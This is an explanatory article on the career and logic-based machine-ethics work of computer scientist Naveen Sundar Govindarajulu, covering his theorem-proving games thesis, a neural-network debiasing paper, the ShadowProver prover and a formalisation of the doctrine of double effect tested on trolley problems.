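# Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu: his career and his logic-based work on machine ethics

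## What is publicly documented about Govindarajulu's education and career?

Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu is a computer scientist whose published work is mostly on logic-based artificial intelligence and machine ethics. He received his doctorate from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI) in 2013 under Selmer Bringsjord, with whom he has written papers since 2010. Their papers on ethics mostly state a moral principle in a formal language, precisely enough that a program can check whether a given act satisfies it. The principle they have worked on most is the doctrine of double effect, which concerns acts that do both harm and good. Philosophers have long debated it in ordinary prose, where a word like "intend" can stay a little vague. Much of the work's interest lies in defining such words exactly enough for a program to use.

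Machine ethics is the attempt to build moral reasoning into a machine, so that a robot could, for example, work out for itself that it must not push a patient. The ethics of the people who make or use the machine, which includes questions such as a law against selling a certain robot, is a separate subject.

First-order logic is a formal language for statements about objects, with symbols for "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). "Every patient has a nurse" becomes ∀x (Patient(x) → ∃y (Nurse(y) ∧ CaresFor(y, x))). A theorem prover is a program that takes a set of assumptions and searches for a proof of another statement. Anyone can check a proof it finds line by line.

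First-order logic is poorly suited to representing states of mind. If the man at the door is my neighbour's brother, whatever is true of one is true of the other, but I may believe that the man at the door is a courier without believing that my neighbour's brother is. Logicians handle this with modal operators, symbols that mark a statement as known, believed, intended or obligatory. In *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) write **K**(a, t, φ) for "agent a knows at time t that φ", and use similar operators for belief (**B**), desire (**D**) and intention (**I**). The statement φ can itself contain operators, so **B**(nurse, t, **D**(patient, t, φ)) means that the nurse believes the patient wants φ.

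### A namesake in the bibliography

dblp, an online bibliography of computer science, is the obvious place to look up his papers, and it is misleading in his case. As it stood in August 2024, dblp's page *Naveen Sundar G.* mixed his work with that of another researcher, who writes on sensor networks and health. Four of the fifteen journal articles on the page appear to be the other person's, to judge by their subjects and co-authors. The form of the name does not separate the two, because Govindarajulu has also signed papers "Naveen Sundar G.", including his first article with Bringsjord.

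Co-authors are a better guide to which papers are his. Bringsjord co-authored everything on the dblp page that is recognisably Govindarajulu's, except a 2007 paper on passwords, the doctoral thesis and a 2020 paper on biased neural networks. A publication count taken straight from dblp will be too high.

### The career in order

The earliest trace of Govindarajulu is a 2007 paper, "Password management using doodles", which he and Sriganesh Madhvanath published at ICMI, a conference on multimodal interfaces. Two later documents connect the pair with Hewlett-Packard. Govindarajulu and Madhvanath's *Doodles for Authentication* (2008) is a technical report numbered HPL-2008-36, in the series of HP's research laboratories. Madhvanath and Govindarajulu's *Authentication System and Method* (2009), a patent application that HP first filed in India in November 2007, gives Madhvanath's address as Bangalore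 and Govindarajulu's as Coimbatore, in Tamil Nadu. Neither document gives a job title, so he may have been an employee, an intern or a student on a project. Given dblp's confusion over the name, the link between this inventor and the later logician also rests on the full name matching, so it is likely but not certain.

The patent application starts from a weakness of fingerprints as passwords: a person whose fingerprint data leaks cannot get a new finger. The remedy is to have the user draw a doodle and to distort the fingerprint according to the doodle's shape before storing it. In one version, the system scales the doodle to the fingerprint image and places an imaginary electric charge wherever the line curves most sharply, with a strength proportional to the curvature. It then shifts each point of the fingerprint by the force that the charges would exert there:

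F(x, y) = Σᵢ qᵢ (z − zᵢ) / |z − zᵢ|³

Here z is the position of the point (x, y), and qᵢ and zᵢ are the strength and position of the i-th charge. A thief who breaks into the system finds only the distorted print, which the user can replace by drawing a different doodle. This work does not use formal logic or address ethics.

His next documented step is an International Fulbright Science and Technology scholarship, which the US State Department sponsored for doctoral study in the United States. RPI's arts centre, EMPAC, lists him as a recipient on an undated page, *Selmer Bringsjord + Naveen Sundar G*. For the 2009 round, the Indian news site Rediff reported about 40 awards worldwide, two principal nominees from India and funding for up to three years. It is unclear which round was his. His first article with Bringsjord came out in 2010, so he had probably reached RPI by then.

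While he was a doctoral student, he and Bringsjord also used EMPAC's building to visualise the infinite, in order to question three claims. EMPAC attributes to Darwin the claim that mathematical thought reduces to the simple problem-solving of dogs and monkeys, to the linguist George Lakoff the claim that humans construct mathematics from bodily motion and metaphor, and to the futurist Ray Kurzweil the claim that AI will soon explode past human intelligence.

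The doctorate is the best-documented step in Govindarajulu's education and career. His thesis, *Uncomputable Games* (2013), is about games whose players prove theorems without knowing any logic. RPI's computer science department names Bringsjord as the advisor and dates the abstract to 12 July 2013, while the RPI library dates the thesis to August 2013.

According to EMPAC, he has been a research scientist at Yahoo "since receiving his PhD". *Crowdsourcing Theorem Proving via Natural Games* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2016), a workshop paper, also gives his affiliation as Yahoo, in Sunnyvale, California. Researchr, a bibliography site, lists the workshop as taking place in New York on 9 July 2016. He also continued his academic work. Bringsjord's laboratory posted a video of Govindarajulu's lecture *Uncomputable Games* (2014) in November 2014, and dblp lists joint papers with Bringsjord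 for every year from 2010 to 2023.

By 2020 his papers listed that laboratory, the Rensselaer AI and Reasoning (RAIR) Lab, as his affiliation. In acknowledgements from February 2021, Bringsjord and colleagues call him "Senior Research Scientist" on a grant from the US Office of Naval Research. It is not clear when he left Yahoo, or whether he held the research post full-time.

Govindarajulu's most recent job on record is "Machine Learning Engineer at Meta (Facebook)", according to a January 2026 copy of the RAIR Lab's alumni list. The entry is undated, so he may have started there years earlier, and he may have left since the lab last updated it. A July 2017 copy of his GitHub profile shows theorem-proving and other code, mostly in Common Lisp, but no job title.

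It is not clear where he studied before RPI or what earlier degrees he holds, and the library's record of his thesis does not list any. There are also no firm start or end dates for his time at HP, Yahoo, the RAIR Lab or Meta.

### His place in Bringsjord's laboratory

Selmer Bringsjord directs the RAIR Lab, which has been running for over two decades, according to his RPI profile. The profile lists his main research areas as logic-based AI and cognitive science, their philosophical foundations, and machine and robot ethics. Govindarajulu joined a programme that was already under way. Bringsjord and colleagues trace their work on ethically correct machines to papers that Bringsjord wrote in 2005 and 2006 with Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello.

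According to the same account, Govindarajulu added a more mature phase over the six years up to 2021, in which he "led on many fronts". He co-wrote that account with two others, so this is partly his description of himself. The paper's references support it on one point, crediting him alone with the first versions of two programs, ShadowProver and Spectra. ShadowProver is a theorem prover that can handle modal operators, and Spectra is a planner, which looks for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. It is harder to tell who contributed which ideas. He is the first author of the 2017 paper on double effect and the 2019 paper on virtuous machines, while Bringsjord comes first on many of the broader philosophical pieces, including their 2018 entry on artificial intelligence in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*.

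Several of his other co-authors were doctoral students at the lab. The RAIR Lab's *Publication List* (2022) and dblp show who worked with him on what:

- John Licato (PhD 2015) worked with him on generating Gödel's first incompleteness theorem by analogy with the liar paradox, and on a robot that passed a human test of self-consciousness.
- Atriya Sen (2017) was a co-author on "ethical operating systems" and on networks of cooperating AI agents.
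- Rikhiya Ghosh (2020) worked on the models of virtue and on adding emotions to the double effect model.
- Matthew Peveler (2020) worked on theorem proving for ethics and on a variant of double effect called triple effect.
- Michael Giancola (2023) worked on ethical decisions under uncertainty and on programs that weigh competing arguments.

Most of them have since left for industry, as Govindarajulu did. The RAIR Lab lists Ghosh at Siemens Healthineers, Peveler at the software company PopSQL and Giancola at Charles River Analytics, while Sen and Licato became professors.

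Much of the money came from the US military. The naval grant ran for six years and funded what Bringsjord and colleagues call "the science and engineering of morally competent AI/robots". Matthias Scheutz led it, with Bringsjord and Bertram Malle as co-leaders. The US Air Force Office of Scientific Research paid for work on new logics and automated reasoners. Both offices also helped to fund ShadowProver and Spectra, according to the acknowledgements of *Toward Cognitive and Immersive Systems* (2017), which Govindarajulu wrote with Peveler and others. IBM and RPI also supported that project. The lab's web page for his 2014 lecture lists a naval project on moral dilemmas under "Past Projects", probably the same grant.

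The RAIR Lab also lists him as an editor of the 2018, 2020 and 2022 proceedings of the International Conference on Robot Ethics and Standards. Bringsjord co-edited only the 2018 volume.

### The 2020 paper on biased neural networks

*Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks* (Savani, White and Govindarajulu, 2020) presented a way to make a trained network treat groups of people more equally. It appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Yash Savani and Colin White were at the company Abacus.AI, but Govindarajulu's affiliation is the RAIR Lab, so the paper is not evidence that the company employed him. It differs from the rest of his papers because it contains no formal logic and is not machine ethics in the sense above. People decide what counts as fair and adjust the network accordingly, and the network does no moral reasoning.

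The paper deals with a common situation in which a developer takes a large network that someone else trained, trains it a little further for a particular task, and then finds that it favours one group. To remedy this, Savani and colleagues adjust the weights, the numbers inside the finished network that determine its output. They call this method intra-processing. Some earlier remedies change the data or the training procedure, which requires retraining the whole network, while others correct only the network's final answers.

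Their target combines accuracy and fairness. Let ρ be the network's accuracy, averaged so that both possible answers count equally, and let μ be a measure of bias, such as the gap between two groups in how often the network gives a favourable prediction. The method looks for weights that maximise

φ = ρ if μ < ε, and φ = 0 otherwise

with ε set at 0.05 in the experiments. A network over the limit scores nothing, however accurate it is.

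Savani and colleagues tried three new ways of searching for such weights. The simplest multiplies every weight by a random number close to 1, repeats this many times and keeps the best result. Another tunes the network one layer at a time. The third is adversarial fine-tuning. Networks normally learn by gradient descent, which requires information about how a small change in each weight would change the score, and most measures of group bias do not provide it. The method therefore trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the first network's bias from small samples of data, and gradient descent can use that estimate.

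They tested the methods on four datasets:

| Dataset | What it contains | Task | Groups compared by |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | over 10,000 criminal defendants | predict reoffending | race, gender |
| Adult Census Income | over 40,000 records from the 1994 US census | predict income above $50,000 | race, gender |
| Bank Marketing | over 48,000 records from a Portuguese bank's phone campaign | predict whether a customer subscribes | age (over 25 or not) |
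| CelebA | over 200,000 photographs of celebrities | classify a face as young, or as smiling | skin tone |

The new methods, and an older one that the team adapted, clearly outperformed three existing techniques that correct only the final answers, sometimes even on the fairness measure that the existing technique was designed for. On the photographs, adversarial fine-tuning tended to do better than the two simpler searches.

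A side experiment may have produced the more useful finding. Savani and colleagues trained the same network from ten random starting points. On the bank data, accuracy hardly varied (mean 0.901, standard deviation 0.002). One measure of bias, the gap between the groups in how often the network correctly recognises a positive case, had a mean close to zero but a standard deviation of 0.051. Two equally accurate networks can therefore differ a good deal in fairness by chance alone, and a developer who checks only accuracy would not notice.

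The paper acknowledges that its comparison with the older techniques was not quite even. The new methods optimised φ, the score used to rank them in the experiments, while each older technique optimised only its own measure of fairness. The new methods could also change the network's weights, which someone with access only to its answers cannot do. The three datasets without images had so few rows that it was hard to keep the bias under the limit on new data.

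## What did his doctoral thesis on theorem-proving games try to do?

Govindarajulu wanted people with no training in logic to find proofs by playing games. His thesis presents two games, the Catabot Rescue Game and the Catabot Building Game, which he describes as the first to capture theorem proving in first-order logic without requiring players to know logic. His longer-term plan, the Uncomputable Games Project, was to give a crowd of players problems that automated theorem provers could not solve, then translate their winning games back into proofs.

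The plan was a response to a shortage of experts. Theorem provers often need human help with hard problems, typically in the form of lemmas, intermediate results that shorten the rest of the proof. In their 2016 workshop paper on the project, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord point out that in fields such as hardware verification, too few people know both the subject and theorem proving. The idea for a solution came from chess. If all the pieces were renamed, experienced players would probably recover their strength much faster than they first acquired it, so their skill depends on the structure of the game and not on the names of the pieces. A game with the same structure as a logic problem might let players use that kind of skill without knowing what the problem was about.

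The paper sets five conditions for such a game. People must want to play it for its own sake, they must not need any logic, and they should not have to deal with formal language. A finished game must yield a readable proof. The game must also stay about as small as the problem. If the problem has |Γ| premises and |Σ| symbols in its vocabulary, the opening position may contain at most |Γ| + 1 + |Σ| objects. The shortest winning game may take at most a constant k times as many moves as the shortest proof has steps. Tiling puzzles can also encode first-order logic, but they fail the readable-proof condition because a "yes" answer may consist of an infinite plane covered in tiles.

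### How a move stands for a proof step

A blob has locked some robotic caterpillars, called catabots, in a room with a door so small that only a catabot with a head and no body can get out. A catabot's body is made of blocks, each with a number of positive or negative legs. Two catabots can mate if one has a positive block and the other a negative block with the same number of legs. Those two blocks cancel, and the child inherits all the others, with duplicates merged. The player wins by breeding a catabot with no body.

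The game uses resolution, a rule that many automated provers use. Resolution works on clauses, which are statements joined by "or" (∨). A block with three positive legs stands for the statement P3, and one with three negative legs stands for ¬P3, "not P3". Together, "P3 or P4" and "P3 or not P4" imply P3, whether or not P4 is true. To prove a conclusion, a resolution prover adds the conclusion's negation to the premises and looks for a contradiction. The contradiction is an empty clause, which the game shows as the catabot without a body.

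Players can solve Level 7 of the game in four moves:

| Move | Parents | Child |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P3 ∨ P4 and P3 ∨ ¬P4 | P3 |
| 2 | P3 and ¬P3 ∨ ¬P2 | ¬P2 |
| 3 | P2 ∨ P4 and P2 ∨ ¬P4 | P2 |
| 4 | P2 and ¬P2 | no body (contradiction) |

Prover9, an established automated prover, found two proofs for this level, each with six steps. The proof from another prover, SNARK, needed at least five. The paper seems to misprint one of the level's clauses as ¬P3 ∨ P1, where Prover9's output has ¬P4 ∨ P1. The printed clause would allow a three-step proof.

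### The first-order games and Slate

The game that people played covers only propositional logic, in which a letter such as P3 stands for a whole statement and there is no "for all" or "there exists". The design for first-order logic, which has both, adds tanks of water on top of the blocks. Each tank represents a variable, and connected tanks represent the same variable in several places. The player drops bricks into the tanks, and bricks can combine into larger ones. Dropping a brick seems to correspond to replacing a variable with a particular thing, as when a statement about every patient becomes a statement about one patient.

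The Building Game is less well documented. The 2016 paper does not name it, but says that the thesis has games for both resolution and natural deduction. Natural deduction is closer to the way people write proofs, in which they assume something, work out what follows and later drop the assumption. Since the Rescue Game handles resolution, the Building Game is probably the one for natural deduction.

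Govindarajulu wanted to show that the games capture first-order theorem proving, which requires each logic problem to correspond to exactly one opening position and each proof to a completed game. He used a simplified mathematical description of Slate, a program from Bringsjord's laboratory in which a user builds a proof by linking formulas on the screen. Slate's proofs are already first-order proofs, so he only needed to match the objects and moves of a game with Slate's formulas and inferences.

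Such a match shows what the games can express, but not whether anyone could play them well. Govindarajulu did not build the full first-order versions or use them to prove a new theorem, and he put both outside the thesis's scope.

### What the players achieved

The propositional game had 50 levels, and the first six were tutorials. A program generated the other 44 by randomly combining four letters and their negations into sets of clauses. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord then used Prover9 to discard the sets that contained no contradiction or had short or shallow proofs.

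The data came from two groups. One was people who downloaded the iPad version, most of whom probably had no training in logic. The other was an introductory logic class whose students had learned propositional logic but not resolution.

| | Public release | Contest in a logic class |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | under ten days | one week |
| Players | about 15 | about 80 |
| Completed games | 400 | 1,766 |
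| Players who solved every level | 4 | 22 |

At least two of the four people who finished the public version had no training in formal logic. One of these two found a shorter proof than Prover9 did on 43 of the 44 generated levels.

The result is striking, but the comparison favoured the players in several ways. The game rewarded short solutions by giving players n + 100/k dollars of play money for solving level n in k moves. Prover9 is built to find a proof, not the shortest one, although the researchers let it look for up to 50 proofs per level. They had also removed the levels on which Prover9 found a short proof, which tends to leave those on which it happened to do badly.

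The researchers chose only levels that Prover9 had already solved. With four letters there are only 16 combinations of true and false, and a computer can check them all immediately. The players therefore showed that untrained people can do formal reasoning without realising it, and sometimes do it elegantly, but they did not achieve the project's aim of finding a proof that a machine had missed.

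Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call the results "nowhere close to a full validation" of their goal. In the 12 July 2013 version of the thesis abstract, Govindarajulu wrote of "early promising results". The August version adds the caveat that there were no experiments for the full first-order case.

### Does undecidability favour human players?

The project's name comes from a theoretical argument. First-order theorem proving is undecidable, so Govindarajulu argues that better algorithms and faster hardware will never be enough to tackle every problem of interest, and that human creativity might help with the rest.

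Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved in 1936 that no program can take any set of first-order premises and any conclusion and always answer correctly whether the conclusion follows. One proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. If a program H could always answer that question, someone could write a program D that takes the text of a program p and uses H to check whether p stops when run on its own text. D would loop forever if p stops, and stop if p does not. When run on its own text, D would then stop exactly when it does not stop, so H cannot exist. First-order premises can describe any program so that "it stops" follows from them exactly when the program does stop. A program that could settle every first-order question would therefore solve the halting problem.

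But a program that works through all possible proofs in order will eventually find one if one exists. If the conclusion does not follow, the program may search forever. The games do not help with this, because winning a game shows that a proof exists, but no position in the game shows that there is no proof.

Undecidability still matters for provable statements. No program can calculate, from a statement's length, an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof, so even the shortest proofs of some short theorems are too long for any real computer to find. If moves correspond to proof steps, though, human players would have to work through the same proofs.

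People escape the limit only if human thought can compute things that no Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can, which is called hypercomputation. If brains do not hypercompute, a crowd of players with computers is just a larger computer, and the theorem applies to it too.

Bringsjord has long argued that people hypercompute. In *A new Gödelian argument for hypercomputing minds based on the busy beaver problem* (2005), he and his co-authors used the largest number of 1s that a Turing machine with n internal states can print before it stops, a function that no program can compute for every n. They called their argument "formidable, not conclusive".

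Govindarajulu joined this debate as a doctoral student. The RAIR Lab lists three papers from 2012 and 2013, all co-written with Bringsjord, that have "hypercomputation" in the title. One is about whether rigorous models of the economy might require hypercomputation. Another, *The Myth of 'the Myth of Hypercomputation'* (2012), is a reply to *The Myth of Hypercomputation* (2004) by the logician Martin Davis. Davis thought that brains certainly execute algorithms and that, although it was unknown whether they do anything else, the simplest assumption was that they do not. In *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*, he mocked the field for taking the established study of non-computability and replacing "non" with "hyper".

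The argument for human players requires that people be capable of hypercomputation, which is a stronger claim than that hypercomputation is a serious idea. There is little evidence for the stronger claim. Nayebi (2012), in *Practical Intractability*, objects that the proposed hypercomputers work only in theory, because accepted physics offers no way to build them. William Rapaport, in *Will AI Succeed?*, notes that no argument for the uncomputability of cognition is as generally accepted as the halting proof. Undecidability is therefore not a good reason to expect people to succeed where programs fail.

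Even without hypercomputation, the games would be useful in practice if ordinary people have insights that provers lack and experts are too scarce to supply them. This case was reasonable in 2013, but AI has since weakened it. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026). The agents are programs, so undecidability limits them as much as it limits Prover9. But they can now do much of the work the project wanted a crowd to do, without anyone having to turn the problem into a game.

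### Proofs in relativity, and proofs that are hard to check

Govindarajulu also used Slate to prove theorems in physics. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Taylor (2015), in *Proof verification and proof discovery for relativity*, built on first-order axioms for relativity by logicians associated with the Rényi Institute in Budapest. One of their theorems is called No Event at Two Places:

if x ≠ y, then ev(m, x) ≠ ev(m, y)

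Here m is any observer, x and y are any points in space and time, and ev(m, x) is the event that m observes at x. The theorem states that an observer never observes the same event at two different points. The team produced a manual proof in Slate, a semi-automated proof and a proof by resolution.

They also give semi-automated proofs of separate branches of the theorem that no observer can move faster than light relative to another. The informal proof is geometric. If an observer moved faster than light, two lines would have to be parallel and also meet, which is impossible. Human mathematicians had already proved all of these theorems. The paper presents the work as a step towards machines that find new ones.

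Finding a proof is usually hard, and checking it is routine. In *Proof Verification Can Be Hard!*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) accept this for ordinary first-order proofs but show that checking is not routine for a more powerful kind. Their example concerns Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Gödel proved that some statements in its language can be neither proved nor disproved from the axioms. The ω-rule closes this gap by allowing a mathematician who has proved φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on to conclude that φ holds for every number.

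Nobody can write down infinitely many premises, so the paper considers a restricted version in which the mathematician supplies a program that, given any number n, produces a proof of φ(n). The program is finite, but accepting the step requires knowing that it will stop with a correct proof for every n.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord prove that no checker can do this in general, even one that may run forever on incorrect proofs as long as it approves every correct one. Suppose there were such a checker. For any machine and input, exactly one of three statements is true: the machine stops with "yes", it stops with "no", or it never stops. With the restricted ω-rule, the true statement always has a proof. One could therefore search for proofs of all three at once, running the checker on every possible text a few steps at a time, until it approved a proof of one. This would solve the halting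 problem, which is impossible.

They describe the result as presumably not new, and offer it as a reminder that people underestimate how hard checking is. The result does not rule out using such a rule in practice. A checker could require a separate proof that the supplied program always works, though it would then reject some correct steps.

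## How did he turn the doctrine of double effect into something a program can check?

In a standard example of the doctrine of double effect, a doctor may give a dying patient morphine for pain even if she foresees that it will shorten his life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen but unintended side effect of a good result, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that result.

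In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017), Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote the doctrine as a list of formal conditions and ran a program on two well-known dilemmas. They chose this principle partly because many legal systems use it and ordinary people seem to as well. In a 2007 study by Marc Hauser and colleagues, participants' choices in a series of dilemmas fitted the doctrine regardless of their ethical views. To automate it, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord needed a logic that could express "intends" and "knows" safely, and a test for when a harm is a means to an end.

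### A logic for knowledge and intention

The swap of names that failed for the belief about the courier is just as unsafe for knowledge. The paper's example is an agent a who knows that the killer is the owner of a knife. Moe owns the knife, but a does not know that Moe is the killer. If "knows" is an ordinary first-order predicate, a contradiction follows:

1. **K**(a, Killer(owner(knife))) (given)
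2. ¬**K**(a, Killer(Moe)) (given)
3. Moe = owner(knife) (given)
4. **K**(a, Killer(Moe)) (from 1 and 3)
5. Contradiction (from 2 and 4)

The three premises can easily all be true, so the fault lies in the logic. This is serious for machine ethics because every statement follows from a contradiction, so a program that reached line 5 could prove that any act is permitted.

They instead used the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC). It belongs to a family of logics that Konstantine Arkoudas and Bringsjord introduced in 2008 to model the false-belief task, a psychological test of whether a child understands that someone else can be mistaken. DCEC is based on the event calculus, a set of axioms for reasoning about what events change over time. A condition that can come and go, such as a trolley being on a certain track, is called a fluent, and Holds(f, t) means that the fluent f is true at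 time t.

DCEC adds **K**, **B**, **D** and **I** to this base, along with operators for perception, communication and common knowledge. The obligation operator, **O**(a, t, φ, χ), means that if φ holds, agent a ought at time t to see to it that χ. Simpler logics of obligation, which leave out the situation φ, are known to produce contradictions.

Rules of inference give the operators their meaning. Under two of these rules, whatever an agent knows is true, and an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, which no human does. The rule that matters most for double effect turns obligations into intentions. If an agent a believes φ, ought to do χ when φ holds, and believes that it has this obligation, then a intends χ. This rule describes an ideal agent, since people often know what they ought to do without intending to do it.

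### How ShadowProver finds proofs

ShadowProver, Govindarajulu's theorem prover for DCEC, is built around an ordinary first-order prover. The two obvious ways to do this both have drawbacks. Treating the operators as ordinary predicates is fast but allows the knife contradiction. Encoding all of DCEC's proof rules in first-order logic is accurate but, in the authors' words, can be "excruciatingly slow".

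ShadowProver alternates between the two kinds of reasoning. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, describe the loop:

1. Replace every modal statement with a plain symbol, its "shadow".
2. Run the first-order prover on the result, and stop if it finds a proof.
3. Otherwise, go back to the original statements and add whatever the modal rules allow.
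4. If this adds nothing new, report failure. If it does, start again.

In the knife example, "a knows that the knife's owner is the killer" becomes p, and "a knows that Moe is the killer" becomes q. Moe's name no longer appears in q, so the fact that Moe owns the knife cannot turn p into q.

The loop has a third step because some proofs need the information that the shadows hide. Suppose John believes that he is happy and believes that he is smiling, and the goal is to prove that he believes he is both happy and smiling. On the first pass, the two beliefs and the goal are three unrelated symbols, so the prover can't find a proof. The modal rules then combine the two beliefs into one, and the next pass succeeds.

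The 2019 paper gives this algorithm only for a small fragment of DCEC. It does not prove that the algorithm is sound (whatever it proves follows from the premises) or complete (it finds a proof whenever one exists), leaving both proofs for future work. Completeness matters because some of the conditions below require that there be no proof of something, such as the agent intending harm. If the prover misses such a proof, the act wrongly passes that condition. Since first-order logic is undecidable, no prover can always confirm that a proof does not exist, so this risk cannot be eliminated.

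### The conditions

Let Γ be everything the program has as premises, including the laws of motion, the situation and the agent's beliefs. "Γ ⊢ φ" means that φ is provable from Γ, and "Γ ⊬ φ" that it is not. A utility function μ gives each effect a value at each moment, positive for good effects and negative for bad ones. The authors assume that someone has already supplied this function. An act passes if it meets five conditions:

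| Condition | In simplified notation |
|---|---|
| The act is not forbidden | Γ ⊬ **O**(not doing the act) |
| Its net utility exceeds a threshold γ | Γ ⊢ total utility > γ |
| The agent intends a good effect | Γ ⊢ **I**(good effect) |
| The agent intends no bad effect | Γ ⊬ **I**(bad effect) |
| No bad effect is a means to a good one | Γ ⊢ ¬(bad effect ▷ good effect) |

The symbol ▷ stands for "is a means to". The paper also requires the act to pass the utility condition when only the intended good effects are counted, so an agent cannot justify a harm with benefits it did not intend.

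The 2017 paper also states a sixth condition, that the agent would rather not face the choice at all, but does not automate it.

The table corrects an apparent slip in the first condition. An act is forbidden if the agent ought not to do it, so the condition should be that this obligation is not provable. The preprint has an extra negation sign, Γ ⊬ ¬**O**(not doing the act), which means that the act cannot be proved to be allowed. Taken literally, this condition would pass forbidden acts and fail provably allowed ones. The published version of *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* has the same extra sign where it lists a system's "prohibitions", so this may simply be the paper's notation for them, and its wording makes the intended meaning clear.

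### When is a harm a means?

The event calculus can represent what an act causes, but not whether one effect is a means to another. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord test for this by listing the objects named in the bad effect, deleting every premise containing any of them, and checking whether the good effect still comes about. If it does, the harm was only a side effect.

They illustrate the test with someone throwing a stone at a window. When the premises about the stone are removed, the window does not break, so the throw was a means to breaking it. The program can prove that the window then stays whole, because the event calculus assumes that things stay as they are unless some event changes them.

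This formula also seems to be misprinted. The preprint defines ⊗(Γ, θ) as the premises that do not mention the objects θ, which are the premises the test should keep. But it then has the program reason from Γ − ⊗(Γ, θ), which contains only the premises the test should remove. The subtraction should not be there, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord appear to have left it in the published version.

Even the corrected test has a weakness, which the authors illustrate with a person hitting a window with a bat. The blow involves both the bat and the window, so the test deletes both. It then gives the right answer for the wrong reason, since the window doesn't break only because it is no longer there. The authors call their definition "far from perfect" but good enough for a first attempt.

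In other cases, the same weakness would make the program give the wrong answer. In the morphine case, the bad effect is the patient's earlier death and the good effect is the same patient's relief from pain. Once the program deletes every premise about the patient, it can no longer derive the pain relief, so it would classify the death as a means to the relief and reject the injection. Many medical uses of the doctrine have this form, with one treatment both helping and harming the same person.

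### The two trolley problems

The trolley problems avoid this weakness because the person harmed is not one of the people saved. A runaway trolley on track 1 is heading for two people, P1 and P2, at positions 4 and 5. In one version, the agent can switch the trolley at position 3 onto track 2, where it will kill a third person, P3. In the other, there is no switch, but the agent can push P3 onto track 1 at position 3, which stops the trolley and kills P3.

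Each death has a utility of −1, everything else counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.5. Doing nothing leads to two deaths and either act leads to one, so each act has a net utility of −1 − (−2) = 1 and passes.

The printed formula for net utility does not give this result. It adds the utilities of the fluents the act starts and subtracts those of the fluents it ends. Saving P1 and P2 ends no fluent, because they are not dead yet, so the formula counts only P3's death. The program probably compares a simulation with the act to one without it, since the paper reports run times for both.

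To check the means condition, the program deletes everything about P3. In the switching case, the trolley still leaves track 1 and the two people live, so P3's death is a side effect. In the pushing case, there is now nobody to push, so the trolley kills the two people. P3's death therefore counts as a means, and pushing fails on this condition alone.

| | Switching | Pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in Γ | 39 | 38 |
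| Simulation without the act | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulation with the act | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Checking the means condition | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| Result | permitted | not permitted |

ShadowProver took another 0.57 seconds, for both cases combined, to check that the acts were not forbidden and that the agent had the right intentions.

These are the answers the doctrine should give, but much of the moral content was in the premises. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote in by hand that the agent ought to save P1 and P2. DCEC's rule about obligations then produces the intention to save them, which meets the third condition. The two researchers would have preferred the agent to derive this obligation from more basic premises, but they point out that experimenters also tell their human subjects to save the people on the track.

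The model also has a narrow notion of intention, in which the agent intends its goal but not the steps it takes to get there. The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed a variant of the doctrine, triple effect, that allows harm as a means as long as the agent does not intend it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord present their model as covering this variant too. But without the means condition, pushing P3 passes all the remaining conditions, because nothing in Γ implies that the agent intends P3's death. Most people would say that someone who pushes a man in front of a trolley to stop it intends at least for the trolley to hit him.

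A defender of pushing might reply that the agent needs P3's body on the track, not his death, and would be glad if he survived. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it among the main criticisms of the doctrine. The program avoids the problem because it deletes the whole person and cannot separate his death from his presence. This works here but goes too far in other cases. If a firefighter burns her hand while carrying two people out of a burning house, the test would count the burn as a means to the rescue, because without her there is no rescue.

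### The missing condition

Later in 2017, in *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord returned to the condition that the agent would rather not face the choice, and split it into two parts. The agent must want to be in a different situation that offers a permitted act with no bad effects. It must also believe that in such a situation it would not do the harmful act.

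The belief is about a counterfactual, a statement of the form "if φ were true, ψ would be true". Under their rule, a counterfactual holds if ψ can be proved from φ and a set of premises from Γ that is consistent with φ. The ordinary "if" of logic would not work here because it makes the whole statement true whenever φ is false. With this rule, the program derived the agent's desire in about 0.8 seconds and its belief in about 8.4 seconds. A footnote calls the formula for the desire a "mere first formulation".

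The rule is too permissive because it can yield opposite conclusions from the same premises, as one of the paper's test problems shows. The premises are that all humans are mortal and that Socrates is human. If one keeps only the general law, one can prove that Socrates would not be human if he were not mortal, which is the result the paper reports. But the rule equally allows one to keep only the fact that Socrates is human, and then one can prove that he would still be human if he were not mortal. A proof that the agent would not do harm in a better situation is therefore weak evidence, because the same premises might also yield a proof that it would.

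### Sacrificing oneself

The 2017 conditions rule out some heroic acts. Someone who jumps in front of the trolley to save two strangers uses his own death as a means, so the act fails the conditions, just as pushing P3 does. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord, Rikhiya Ghosh and Peveler revised the doctrine to allow harm as a means if the agent knows that the harm falls only on itself. Because DCEC counts only true beliefs as knowledge, a robot that wrongly thinks nobody else is in danger does not qualify for this exception.

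The revision changes two other conditions. The agent now has to *believe* that the act is not forbidden and that it does enough good. This suits a doctrine about an agent's state of mind, but a badly misinformed agent could pass the test.

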